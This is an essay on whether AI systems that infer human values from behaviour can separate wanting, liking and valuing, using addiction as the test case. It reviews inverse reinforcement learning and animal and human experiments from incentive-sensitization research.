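# Wanting, liking and valuing in addiction: could an AI that infers values tell them apart?

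## The question: does a smoker value smoking?

Addiction is a condition in which people keep taking a drug, or repeating an activity, despite serious harm to themselves. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe its core as intense urges that persist in the face of dire consequences, often alongside a sincere desire to quit, and sometimes when the person no longer expects to like the drug much. This makes addiction a hard case for researchers trying to build value-inferring AIs, which estimate what a person values from their behavior, statements or bodily responses and then act on the estimate. Such an AI can often treat a repeated choice as a sign that the person values the thing chosen, but addiction makes that inference doubtful.

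Steinhardt and Evans illustrate the difficulty in a post on inverse reinforcement learning, the technique of inferring people's goals from their actions. Their example is Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the harm or thinks he would relapse anyway. His behavior could mean that he values smoking, or that he places no value on it and smokes because the addiction is powerful.

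Both theories predict that Bob will smoke tomorrow, but they have different implications for how an assistant should help him. If Bob values smoking, a good assistant keeps cigarettes in the house, finds the cheapest shop and books hotel rooms with a balcony. If he does not, the same services sustain a habit he does not value. Steinhardt and Evans expect a helpful system to hold back, for instance by not offering Bob cigarettes at random moments. They say this would not be paternalism, because the system would not be imposing anyone else's values on him. That is true only if Bob does not value smoking. If he does, an assistant that quietly keeps cigarettes away from him is overriding his values, so a designer cannot avoid the problem by always favouring health.

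Bob's case is harder than it looks because he never says that he wants to stop. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, had used an easier example, a man who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regards his own actions as regrettable. A system could at least compare what that smoker says with what he does. Bob shows no such conflict, even when offered a cure, and the theory that he values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour across a wide range of imagined situations. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard algorithms would not find his true values even with unlimited data on what he would do in those situations. They argue that people who favour the addiction theory rely on experience with addictive behaviour and insight into what people care about, and that such insight is difficult to write down as the formal assumptions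 of a model.

A sceptic could reply that Bob simply prefers to smoke, and that any wish he has not to be a smoker is just a mistaken belief about his own preferences. This reply has some merit, since people do disown things that they plainly choose. But it uses "prefers" for several states that may not occur together.

### Wanting, liking and valuing

Wanting, which neuroscientists call incentive salience, is the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on attention and action, whether or not the person enjoys the reward or has it as a goal. A cue is a signal that has come to predict the reward, such as the sight of an ashtray or the end of a meal. Liking is the pleasure that a person feels when consuming the reward, or that shows in bodily reactions such as facial expressions. Valuing something is judging it worth having or doing, in the sense that the person would want a helper to promote it.

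*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) distinguishes wanting in this sense from the everyday sense, in which "I want to see Rome" reports a conscious goal. A conscious goal typically rests on memories that a person can state and on expectations about which action leads to which outcome. Wanting often comes in short peaks when a person meets a cue, and it makes the cue itself attractive and hard to ignore. Normally the two occur together, and wanting makes the goal more urgent, but they can also conflict. *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (Berridge and Robinson, 2016) describes a recovering addict who genuinely desires to abstain but relapses after encountering drug cues or vividly imagining the drug.

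Cues strongly affect how much smokers want to smoke. According to *"Wanting" versus "needing" related value*, a meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies, pictures of cigarettes lead smokers to smoke more even when they have already smoked to satiety. Robinson and Berridge mention that flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving (a conscious urge that they could report) on a long flight until it nears its end and they will soon be able to smoke. This is presumably because being on the aeroplane is a cue that smoking is unavailable, although the growing time without nicotine could explain part of the rise in craving. The attendants' opinion of smoking as a part of their lives probably doesn't change much between take-off and descent.

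In everyday life, wanting, liking and valuing sometimes occur together and sometimes separately. In *Approving reinforces low-effort behaviors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Scott Alexander gave an example of each of the eight ways that wanting, liking and approving can be present or absent. By approving of a thing, he meant having thoughts about it that fit one's picture of oneself. This is close to valuing, though a person may approve of an activity without wishing for any help with it. When romantic love goes well, people want their partner's company, enjoy it and approve of it. A friend of Alexander's no longer enjoys coffee or gets any boost from it, yet feels that she has to have it when she gets up, which is wanting on its own. Alexander himself doesn't want heroin and finds it repugnant, but he is sure he would like it if he took it. He approves of working in a soup kitchen but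 doesn't feel drawn to it or enjoy it.

Of the eight examples, his disc golf is the most instructive for Bob's case. Alexander plays every day and seethes when he can't, but feels only stress and anger during play. He still approves of the pastime, because he needs the sport and it gives him time with his family. An observer who could measure wanting and liking perfectly would get the same readings for the disc golfer and the coffee drinker, a strong pull with little pleasure, yet only the disc golfer values his activity. These are one writer's remarks about himself and a friend, so they carry no weight as data, but they are enough to show that a person can value something he wants and barely enjoys. Robinson and Berridge count nicotine among the drugs that are not strongly pleasurable. Even if Bob gets almost no pleasure from his cigarettes, it does not follow that he places no value on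 them.

Some researchers think wanting and liking are more closely connected than this. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* treats them as two aspects of one reward value, which appear at different times. Suppose a person has an even chance of receiving fruit juice, worth 1 if it arrives and 0 if it does not. Before the outcome, the motivational state has a value of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Afterwards, the person has either the juice, worth 1, or nothing. On this view, people are normally willing to work for a thing to the extent that they find it pleasant. The disagreement is partly about how common the exceptions are. Addiction is the leading candidate for one, since incentive-sensitization theory holds that repeated drug use can amplify wanting without amplifying liking.

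### From actions to a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a set of states a person can be in (Bob is at his desk, or outside with a colleague who is lighting up), a set of actions (smoking and not smoking), and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action. A reward function, R, assigns a number to each action in each state, representing how good it is for the person to take that action there. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies R and the machine learns how to act. The inverse method instead infers R from a record of someone's states and actions.

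The Bayesian version of the method starts from a prior, P(R), which expresses how plausible each reward function is before any observation. It then applies the formula

P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) × P(R)

where the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The probability of a reward function, given what the person did, depends on how probable those actions would be if that reward function were the true one, multiplied by the prior. To compute the middle term the algorithm needs an assumption about how people turn what they value into what they do. This assumed process is the planner, and it may be rational or flawed.

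The usual planner is nearly rational. In the form that Evans and colleagues take as their starting point, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its expected utility, EU, which is the total reward that the person can expect from that action onwards:

P(action a in state s) ∝ exp(α × EU(a, s))

The number α sets the amount of noise. At α = 0 the person chooses at random, and as α grows the person picks the best action almost every time. Under this planner, daily smoking is much more likely if the reward function makes smoking very rewarding than if it makes smoking worthless. Each cigarette Bob smokes therefore raises the estimate of how strongly he prefers to smoke.

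A small calculation shows how fast this happens. Suppose that α is 1, that each occasion is a separate choice, and that there are two possible reward functions. In the first, a cigarette is worth 2 units more than abstaining, and in the second it is worth 2 units less. The probability of smoking on each occasion is about 0.88 under the first and 0.12 under the second, a ratio of roughly 7.4 to 1. Even if the designer sets the prior so that the second function starts out 1,000 times more probable, after four cigarettes the first is about 3 times more probable.

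Adding more noise to the model does not help much. Someone who chooses noisily makes mistakes in every direction, whereas a smoker who would rather not smoke makes the same mistake many times a day. Evans and colleagues use their own example of a smoker to argue that people depart from the best choice systematically, and that a model that treats these departures as random error can predict behaviour well and still fail to identify what the person values. They also showed that changing a model's assumptions about how someone plans can reverse the preference it infers. In one of their examples, an agent ate at a donut shop in two episodes out of three and at a vegetarian café in the third. A model that allowed for temptation by whatever is close at hand gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, while a model without that allowance inferred a preference for donuts. A probability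 of 0.59 is only slightly better than even, and it comes from three observations of an invented agent, but both models used the same observations.

The assumption of near-optimal choice is still standard. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, call it a big limitation that becomes more pressing as AI assistants become more personalised. They relax the assumption for people who are still finding out what is good for them, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. One of their results concerns a learner whose average shortfall, measured against the best available action, shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can do well at identifying this learner's best action by guessing that it is whatever the learner did last. This rule is sensible for the film viewer, but for Bob it gives "smoke" every time.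 If Bob does not value smoking, his shortfall never shrinks, so the guarantee behind the rule does not apply to him. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also note that no method of this kind can recover the exact reward function from behaviour, and later proofs extend this limit to the planner.

### Three kinds of signal and two questions

An AI could use three kinds of evidence about Bob: his behaviour (what he buys, what he does when a cue appears, what he will pay to keep cigarettes away), his reports (what he says he wants, enjoys or regrets) and his physiology (facial reactions, heart rate, brain activity). Each can mislead in a different way.

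Behaviour can reflect a conscious goal, wanting, or neither. Robinson and Berridge repeat a story from the psychologist Guthrie, who was telling a caller that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid a smoke when the caller pointed out that he was smoking. Lighting a cigarette had become so attached to the end of eating that it started by itself, so it would be odd to say that Guthrie valued that cigarette. Reports can mislead in a different way. Berridge argues that people who try to give the emotional reasons for a choice may construct false explanations based on what they think they should feel. Yet of the three signals, only a report would let Bob ask for help with quitting. Physiology may reveal a pull or a pleasure that the person is unaware of, but a racing heart at the sight of a lighter doesn't show how the person thinks they should live.

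Two questions are easy to confuse: whether an observer can tell if a response reflects wanting, liking or valuing, and which of these should count when an AI decides what to do for someone. Experiments can make progress on the first. But two assistants could agree on every measurement of Bob, and one might still buy his cigarettes because he reaches for them, while the other might not because he gets no pleasure from them. They would disagree about which behaviour counts as evidence of value. This is a normative assumption, which observation alone cannot supply.

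The two questions need separate answers. A perfect measure of wanting would not settle whether Bob's assistant should serve his wanting. A designer who had decided that only considered judgements should count would still need a way to find them in a man who has never said he would like to stop.

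## Animal experiments that separate wanting from liking

Experimenters can alter one system in a rat's brain and then measure separately how hard the rat pursues a reward and how it reacts when the reward arrives, which they cannot do with Bob. Most of the experiments that separate wanting from liking in this way come from Kent Berridge, Terry Robinson and their colleagues at the University of Michigan. These experiments are also the main support for incentive-sensitization theory, which Robinson and Berridge first published in 1993.

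### The claims of the theory

For much of the twentieth century, the usual explanation of addiction was that people start taking a drug because it is pleasant and, once they develop tolerance, keep taking it to escape the distress of withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge point to cases this explanation does not cover. Cocaine is addictive even though it causes only weak withdrawal, and people who complete a detoxification programme often relapse months or years later, when withdrawal is long over.

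Robinson and Berridge's alternative starts with dopamine, a chemical messenger that neurons in the midbrain release into the nucleus accumbens and nearby regions deep in the forebrain. In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine produced the pleasure of a reward. Robinson and Berridge claim that it produces wanting, especially when a cue appears, and that liking depends on other mechanisms.

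They also claim that repeated drug use sensitizes the dopamine system, so that the drug releases more dopamine than it did at first. Researchers first observed sensitization in animals' movements. Robinson and Berridge (2000), in *The psychology and neurobiology of addiction*, describe rats with damage to the dopamine system on one side of the brain, which turn in circles when given amphetamine. Over ten sessions, three or four days apart, the same dose made them turn more and more. Animals can stay hypersensitive for months or years after the last dose. But some rats sensitize quickly while others given the same dose hardly sensitize at all, and genes, hormones and earlier stress contribute to the difference.

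If dopamine produces wanting, and drugs lastingly sensitize dopamine systems in some individuals, then the drug's cues should make those individuals want it more and more, whatever happens to their enjoyment of it. Pairing the drug with particular cues directs the extra wanting at the drug rather than at everything. The theory requires only that wanting grow faster than liking. Critics have sometimes thought it requires liking to fall as addiction develops, and Robinson and Berridge accept part of the blame because a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking falling. They also did not mean the theory to explain all drug use. By their figures, 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and many of the others may never have sensitized.

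One objection to the second claim was that experimenters had injected the drugs instead of letting the animals take them. Some researchers found no sensitization in rats that could take cocaine for six or more hours a day. Later experiments found it in such rats thirty days after the drug had stopped, which suggests that tolerance had temporarily masked it. Rats sensitize even more strongly when they take cocaine in short binges separated by pauses, which is closer to how people use it.

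### How to measure liking and wanting in a rat

Researchers measure liking with the taste-reactivity test, in which they put a solution directly into an animal's mouth and watch its face. Human infants lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, and apes, monkeys and rats react in similar ways. Because the animal does nothing to get the taste, its reaction does not depend on how hard it would have worked for it.

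The test has a serious limitation for studying addiction, because a rat that receives cocaine through a vein has no taste to react to. The best evidence that dopamine does not affect liking therefore comes from experiments with sugar, and applying it to drugs requires a further inference. Researchers also have to infer pleasure from the rat's bodily reaction, since the rat cannot confirm that it feels any.

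The simplest measures of wanting are whether an animal approaches a thing and how much effort it will spend to reach it. A more selective test measures the effect of a cue. A rat learns that pressing a lever earns sugar and, separately, that a sound predicts sugar. The experimenter then plays the sound and counts the extra presses. Some rats also approach and nibble a cue that predicts food, instead of going to where the food will appear. Robinson and Berridge report that a cue followed by food half the time can attract rats more strongly than one that is always followed by food. This suggests that a cue's pull does not simply track how much reward the animal should expect.

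### Taking dopamine away and adding it

Berridge and his colleagues tested whether dopamine produces pleasure by injecting rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons. If it did, rats without dopamine should stop licking their lips at sugar. Rats that lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the neighbouring striatum never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they still showed the normal liking reactions when sugar solution flowed into their mouths.

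Two further results count against the possibility that the damage had reduced the rats' facial reactions to reflexes unconnected to pleasure. After the experimenters gave the same rats an aversion to the sweet taste, they gaped at it and shook their heads. A drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine increased their liking reactions. Their reactions could still change in either direction, so their normal reaction to sugar is evidence about how much they liked it. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, a review that included a further study of this kind, Berridge and Robinson (1998) concluded that dopamine mediates neither the pleasure of rewards nor learning about them, and that its likely role is to make them wanted.

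Experiments on mice that cannot make dopamine support the claim that animals can learn about rewards without it. According to the review *Dopamine in the Brain*, these mice could learn where the food was in a T-shaped maze if they first received caffeine, which roused them without involving dopamine. They showed what they had learned on a later day, after a drug had restored their dopamine. Without dopamine, they could like a reward and learn where it was, but they did not seek it.

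An animal that does nothing after its dopamine is removed may simply be unable to act. Raising dopamine avoids this problem. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a 2015 review of research on the loss of pleasure, reports that animals with raised dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet rewards while their liking reactions stay the same. The evidence it cites includes work on mice by Peciña and colleagues.

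*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes a test that also shows when the extra wanting occurs. Rats that received a tiny injection of amphetamine in the nucleus accumbens pressed a lever in stronger bursts when a sugar cue was present. The cue lasted about thirty seconds, and the extra pressing began and ended with it. Amphetamine made no difference during an irrelevant cue or when there was no cue. Rats sensitized by a series of drug binges some weeks earlier showed the same bursts during the sugar cue. In related experiments, these treatments did not increase liking for sugar.

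Some researchers interpret such results as a change in how much effort an animal will spend, rather than in how attractive the reward is. *Putting desire on a budget*, a 2012 paper, cites experiments by Salamone and colleagues in which changes in dopamine did not alter which food animals preferred when all the food was free. Dopamine mattered when the preferred food took work to get. A general readiness to work would not explain why the amphetamine bursts came only with the sugar cue. But given the free-food result, an animal with more dopamine may work harder for a food without ranking it any higher. Under either interpretation, the extra work is not evidence of extra pleasure.

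*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* also argues against the split on evolutionary grounds. It holds that it is efficient for genes to specify each reward once, so that the same specification makes an animal seek the reward and enjoy getting it. This is a good reason to expect wanting and liking to go together in ordinary life, but it does not rule out separating them, and a drug that acts directly on dopamine neurons could do so.

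### A disgusting cue that becomes attractive at once

The results so far are compatible with the idea that a cue's pull is a memory of past reward, which dopamine strengthens or weakens. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested a case with no pleasant memory to strengthen. (This Robinson is Mike Robinson, not the co-author of the theory.) Rats learned that whenever a metal lever slid into the cage, a solution as salty as the Dead Sea would follow, and they began to shrink from the lever. The experimenters then depleted the rats of sodium, a state the animals had never experienced, and showed them the lever again. The rats immediately jumped on it and gnawed it, although the solution had tasted disgusting every time they had tried it.

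Zhang and colleagues report a similar experiment in which they recorded from neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region through which the brain's reward circuits send their output. One tone predicted sugar, a second predicted a solution three times as salty as sea water, and a third predicted nothing. At first only the sugar tone made the neurons fire strongly. After a night of sodium depletion, the salt tone produced at least as much firing as the sugar tone, before the rats had tasted salt in that state. The neurons' response to the other two tones did not increase.

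The salt experiments separate wanting from what the animal has learned about the reward, but not from liking, because a sodium shortage also makes salt taste good, as Zhang and colleagues note. Berridge traces the idea of separating wanting from learning to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. Bindra proposed that a cue takes on some of the motivational force of the reward it predicts. Toates added that this force depends on the animal's current state, so a food cue attracts an animal more when it is hungry.

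### The kappa model

The learning model that Zhang and colleagues set out to amend gives each cue a stored value, V, which is the total reward that the cue predicts, with later rewards counting for less:

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The animal updates V only when what happens differs from what it predicted. On this model, the salt lever should stay repulsive until the rat has tasted salt again and found it good.

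Zhang and colleagues keep V as it is and add a factor, κ (kappa), for the animal's present state. When κ is 1, the state is the same as during learning and the cue's pull equals its stored value. Hunger, amphetamine or sensitization can push κ above 1, and satiety can push it below. The factor acts on the learned value in one of two ways:

pull of the cue = κ × V, or pull of the cue = V + log κ

The multiplied form suits cases where something already attractive becomes more or less so. If a sugar cue has a stored value of 1.3 and amphetamine raises κ from 1 to 2, the cue's pull doubles to 2.6 the next time it appears, even though the rat has learned nothing in between. When the amphetamine wears off, the pull returns to 1.3.

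Multiplying by κ cannot make a repulsive cue attractive, though. If the salt lever has a stored value of −1.3 and κ is 5, multiplication gives −6.5, which makes the lever far more repulsive. Adding log κ instead gives about +0.3, because the natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.6. The rat now approaches the lever, even though the lever's stored value is still −1.3.

Zhang and colleagues did not let κ be negative because that would reverse the order of preferences. If three salt solutions have values of −0.5, −1 and −1.5, multiplying by −1 makes the most disgusting solution the best. Adding 1.6 instead gives 1.1, 0.6 and 0.1, so all three become attractive and the mildest remains the best, which Zhang and colleagues consider more realistic.

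The model also makes a prediction about cues in sequence. Zhang and colleagues trained rats with one cue, then a second, then sugar. In the model, κ acts only on the reward that is immediately due, so raising it should strengthen the pull of the second cue and leave the first unchanged. With a reward of 1 and a γ of 0.9, the first cue has a pull of 0.9 and the second a pull of 1. If κ rises to 3, the second cue's pull rises to 3 and the first's stays at 0.9. In the experiment, amphetamine and earlier sensitization both shifted the firing of ventral pallidum neurons towards the second cue, from its first presentations, and did not change their response to the sugar. The test assumes that the rats want the second cue most. The rats poked their noses into the sugar dish much more often during that cue, which supports the assumption.

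The model describes the behaviour better than it explains it. Nobody measures κ separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and the modeller chooses between multiplying and adding according to whether the cue changed from bad to good. Planning might also explain the result, since a rat could work out that salt is now useful and that the lever signals salt. Zhang and colleagues concede that such planning could revalue a cue without a new taste of salt, but reply that a plan should persist when the cue disappears, whereas the rats' extra effort fades within moments. Planning also doesn't easily explain why the rats gnaw the metal lever.

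More dopamine activity does not always go with more pursuit, either. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, a 2019 study of rats, fits the salt results well. A salty taste lowered dopamine neuron activity below baseline in normal animals, but after sodium depletion it produced larger peaks than sugar had earlier. But in *Phasic Stimulation of Midbrain Dopamine Neuron Activity Reduces Salt Consumption*, experimenters used light to excite dopamine neurons in sodium-hungry mice, and the mice ate less of the saltiest jelly on offer. This may be because each appetite has its own κ in the model, and stimulation that isn't linked to a particular cue does not raise κ for salt.

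### Rats that pursue pain

The most extreme separation of wanting from liking comes from experiments in which the animal pursues something painful. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) used a virus to make neurons in part of the amygdala respond to laser light. The amygdala is a brain region that helps give things emotional importance. A metal rod stuck out from the cage wall and shocked any rat that touched it. The laser switched on whenever a rat came within two centimetres of the rod.

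Control rats, whose virus did not respond to light, touched the rod once or twice and then kept away, and most of them kicked bedding over it, as rats do with a threat. The stimulated rats touched it about five times on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. About two thirds of them chewed it and took shocks to the mouth. When the experimenters put a barrier in the way, all five rats tested climbed over it repeatedly. In a different cage with no rod, stimulated rats poked their noses into a hole to hear a sound that had accompanied the shocks, and did so more than three times as often as for a sound from their home cage.

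Warlow and colleagues infer that the shocks still hurt, because the stimulated rats flinched and drew back just as the controls did. That is reasonable, but flinching is a less precise measure of displeasure than facial reactions are of liking sugar. The laser did not just make the rats chew whatever was near, because they showed no such interest in a wooden block or an identical rod without current.

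Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment with more animals and tested another explanation, that the laser itself felt good and the rats put up with the shocks to get it. They let the rats switch on the laser directly, with no rod present. About 60% did so, some hundreds of times. The rats that never switched it on had still touched the rod nearly as often as the others, about 14 times a session compared with 17. The laser in the rod experiment also came on when a rat came within two centimetres of the rod, so a rat that wanted only the laser did not need to touch the rod.

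This answers most of the objection but perhaps not all of it. When Nguyen and Berridge turned the laser off for a day, contacts with the rod fell to less than a quarter of their former level. When they turned it on again, the rats that had worked for the laser made about 16 contacts and those that had ignored it made about 9. The difference was not statistically significant, but only eleven rats had ignored the laser, and a test with so few animals could easily miss a real effect. The pleasure of the laser may therefore explain some of the attraction to the rod, though it can hardly explain the attraction in rats that had shown no interest in the laser.

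### Other explanations of addictive pursuit

Nobody has shown that addicted people are in the same condition as these rats. Other theories explain persistent drug use differently, and the differences matter for Bob because they concern what he gets from a cigarette.

According to opponent-process theory, people with addictions take drugs mainly for relief. A drug sets off a pleasant process, and the body responds with an unpleasant one that restores balance. With repeated use the unpleasant process grows, so the drug gives less pleasure, its absence hurts more, and the person takes it mainly to feel normal. Robinson and Berridge agree that many people take drugs for this reason, but they deny that it is the core of addiction. Some antidepressants produce withdrawal symptoms, yet nobody takes them compulsively. Rats that had stopped pressing a lever for heroin were more likely to start again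 after a small dose of heroin than after a drug that brought on signs of withdrawal. Withdrawal may also drive drug use partly by increasing the pull of drug cues, as hunger increases the pull of food.

A habit theorist would say that Bob may get nothing. In modern versions of this theory, an action is a habit if it persists after its outcome has lost its value. Robinson and Berridge object that this defines a habit only by what it lacks. Excessive wanting would also make an action persist, so the test cannot distinguish it from habit. They add that people with addictions have to find money, locate a seller and negotiate a purchase, often in new circumstances, which a fixed routine could not do. The rats that climbed the barrier are similar evidence, since they had never met that obstacle before. Some habit theorists have replied that addictive habits have a special urgency. Robinson and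 Berridge answer that if the urgency is a motive, it explains the behavior in the same way as wanting.

The third rival explanation is weak self-control. Drugs may damage the frontal regions of the brain that restrain impulses, or those regions may have been weak before any drug use. Robinson and Berridge have long accepted that weak self-control contributes, and it can occur alongside excessive wanting. Rats that are drawn to cues, for example, also tend to have poorer control of their attention. Robinson and Berridge differ only in holding that excessive wanting comes first and creates the urges that self-control then fails to restrain.

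Some researchers go further and deny that addictive drug use is compulsive at all, arguing that it is a choice like any other. Experiments that give animals an alternative to the drug bear on this claim. Warlow and colleagues let rats choose between sugar and intravenous cocaine, and the five control rats divided their choices about evenly. In another eleven rats, the amygdala laser came on with one of the two rewards, and by the fourth day these rats chose that reward 87% of the time, whether it was sugar or cocaine. They went for it within about three seconds, but took more than a minute and a half to go for the other reward when it was the only one available.

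Robinson and Berridge can reply to the even split that only vulnerable individuals sensitize, and only after enough exposure. They also hold that compulsive wanting distorts choice without overriding it, so an addicted person can still respond to incentives and often resist. These replies are plausible, but they make the theory harder to test. If researchers call an animal vulnerable only after it has come to prefer the drug, then an animal that chooses sugar can never count as evidence against the theory. They would need to measure sensitization first and then see whether it predicts the choice.

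It is also uncertain whether one account covers every drug. *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility ('liking') and decision utility ('wanting')*, a 2019 review, argues that the setting affects responses to heroin and cocaine so differently, in both rats and people, that no model with a single dopamine mechanism can explain both drugs. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) answer yes, but admit that this is controversial. As supporting evidence, their earlier thirty-year review noted that cues for heroin and fentanyl activate dopamine neurons in rats.

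### From pursuit to value

In their 2000 paper, Robinson and Berridge warned against a circular explanation of drug taking. Psychologists call a drug a positive reinforcer if animals repeat the actions that lead to it, so saying that animals take the drug because it is a reinforcer amounts to saying that they take it because they take it. Explaining Bob's smoking by a reward function that an algorithm has fitted to it would be circular in the same way. The function summarises what he pursues, but it gives no reason to think that he pursues it for pleasure.

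Amphetamine and sensitization both made rats pursue sugar more without making them like it more. An observer therefore cannot infer strong pleasure from strong pursuit, at least where a drug may have acted on the dopamine system. If a cue can become more or less attractive within a minute with no new learning, an algorithm that assumes a fixed reward function would have to treat the change as noise or as a new preference.

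Unlike wanting and liking, valuing could not be identified by measuring rats better. The salt-hungry rat and the shock-rod rat both approached something they would normally avoid, because a change in the brain or body had made it attractive. The natural judgement that the first change was useful and the second a malfunction depends on a view of what is good for a rat, which counts of licks or lever presses cannot provide. The rats' behaviour when the laser was off does not establish their real values either. If it did, the same reasoning would make a rat's real attitude to salt the disgust it feels when it has plenty of sodium, and its appetite for salt when it badly needs some a distortion.

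## Human experiments and what people report

Researchers can measure how hard a person works for a drug, as they can with a rat, and they can also ask how much the person enjoyed it. But according to incentive-sensitization theory, wanting need not be conscious, so people may be unable to report it accurately. If people's ratings of wanting and liking agree, the two may go together, or people may be answering both questions in the same way.

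### Morphine that people worked for but did not report liking

The most direct human evidence that wanting and liking can separate comes from only five people. In *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts*, Lamb, Preston and colleagues (1991) recruited volunteers with a history of injecting heroin and gave them a lever to press. Every 100 presses briefly turned on a light. After 3,000 presses, the light stayed on for fifteen minutes and the volunteer received an injection into a muscle. Volunteers could earn one injection each weekday, and each dose of morphine was available for a week.

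The five volunteers did not keep working for a placebo. Four of them kept working for 3.75 mg of morphine, and all five did so for 7.5, 15 and 30 mg. Lamb and colleagues also asked them how much they liked the drug and what they thought it was. Their answers at 3.75 mg did not differ from those for the placebo, and their answers at the middle doses were inconsistent. They reported liking the drug and identified it as "dope" only at 30 mg.

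Lamb and colleagues concluded that how hard people work for an opioid does not always correspond to how it makes them feel. This is a problem for any theory that people take opioids for the euphoria. A critic could reply that questionnaires given to five people could easily miss a small pleasure. Something about the 3.75 mg dose of morphine must have mattered to the volunteers, because four of them kept working for it after they had all given up on the placebo. They may have felt drawn to the drug without enjoying it, or it may have given them a slight comfort that did not register on scales designed to detect a high. The light had presumably become a cue, but it came with the placebo too, so it was not enough on its own to keep them pressing.

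This reply is less convincing for the middle doses, which were two and four times as large. All five volunteers worked for them, yet the reports were still inconsistent. Each injection took 3,000 presses, which is a lot of work for a pleasure that people do not reliably notice.

Pressing a lever for a drug does not show how strongly a person is drawn to it compared with other things they might want. Heishman, Schuh and Schuster (2000), in *Reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in human opioid abusers*, gave five male opioid users two levers, one for morphine and one for money. On Mondays the men received that week's dose so that they knew what they would be working for. On three later days, each completed run of presses earned either a ninth of the dose or one dollar, and the runs grew longer as the session went on. The larger the dose, the more the men worked for morphine and the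 less for money. When the researchers raised the payment to two dollars, the men worked less for the smallest dose that had kept them pressing before, but no less for the largest. People may therefore work for a small dose as much because little else is on offer as because they are strongly drawn to the drug.

### Lowering and raising dopamine in people

Researchers cannot destroy people's dopamine neurons, but they can lower dopamine for a few hours with a drink of amino acids that leaves out the ones the body uses to make dopamine. In experiments by Marco Leyton and colleagues, this reduced people's craving for a drug but not the euphoria it gave them. Similarly, rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine still licked their lips at sugar. The human result also fills a gap in the rat evidence, which concerned pleasure from a taste and not from a drug. The measure of wanting is weaker,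 though. The rats stopped seeking food altogether, whereas the people only reported their craving, and someone may crave a drug less and still take the same amount.

Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons, which makes movement slow and stiff, and medication restores some of the missing dopamine activity. Some patients start taking the medication compulsively, in larger amounts than their symptoms require. Defenders of incentive-sensitization theory think raised dopamine has produced excessive wanting in these patients. But the patients also have a simpler reason to take more, since they can be unable to move properly when a dose wears off. Defenders must also explain why most patients on such medication never overuse it. Their usual answer is that only some individuals sensitize, a claim that also made the theory hard to test in rats.

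### Drinkers who enjoyed alcohol more

The main evidence on the other side comes from the Chicago Social Drinking Project, which has followed the same drinkers since 2004. In *A Prospective 5-Year Re-Examination of Alcohol Response in Heavy Drinkers*, King, Hasin and colleagues (2015) tested the main theories of addiction by giving people alcohol in a laboratory and again five years later. *Subjective Responses to Alcohol* (2021) adds a third round of tests after ten years.

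The project began with 190 adults aged 21 to 35. The heavy drinkers had 10 to 40 drinks a week and binged weekly, and the light drinkers had one to five a week. None was dependent on alcohol. In each round, every participant came in twice, once for an alcoholic drink dosed by body weight and once for a placebo that tasted slightly of alcohol. Neither the participants nor the staff knew which drink was which, and the researchers told participants that the drink might contain a stimulant, a sedative, alcohol, a placebo or a mixture. Over the next three hours, participants answered two questions by marking a 100-millimetre line: "do you LIKE the effect you are feeling now?" for liking, and "would you like MORE of what you consumed, right now?" for wanting. The researchers subtracted the placebo-day ratings from the alcohol-day ratings.

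After ten years the researchers could still reach 184 of the participants, and 39 of these had alcohol use disorder, the current diagnosis for problem drinking. These 39 had liked alcohol more than the others from the start, by an estimated 11 points out of 100, with a standard error of about 5. If addiction were a matter of wanting without liking, they should have got no special pleasure from alcohol. Across all participants, people who liked alcohol more in the first test went on to drink heavily more often, and so did people who wanted more of it. The correlation was 0.19 in both cases, so either rating accounts for only about 4% of the variation in later heavy drinking.

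*Subjective Responses to Alcohol* nevertheless presents the results as support for incentive-sensitization theory, because over the decade wanting rose in the drinkers who developed the disorder, compared with those who did not (p = 0.001). Their liking stayed high, and its smaller rise was not statistically significant. The theory requires only that wanting grow faster than liking, so high liking does not refute it.

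But a significant rise in wanting and a non-significant rise in liking do not show that the two rises differ significantly. The gap between the groups widened by 2.2 units per step of time for wanting (standard error 0.7) and by 1.1 units for liking (standard error 0.6). If the two estimates were independent, the difference of 1.1 would have a standard error of √(0.7² + 0.6²), or about 0.9, and could easily be due to chance. The same people gave both ratings, so the estimates are probably not independent, and a direct test might well be more sensitive. The paper compares each rise with zero but not with the other, so the theory's central claim remains untested in these data.

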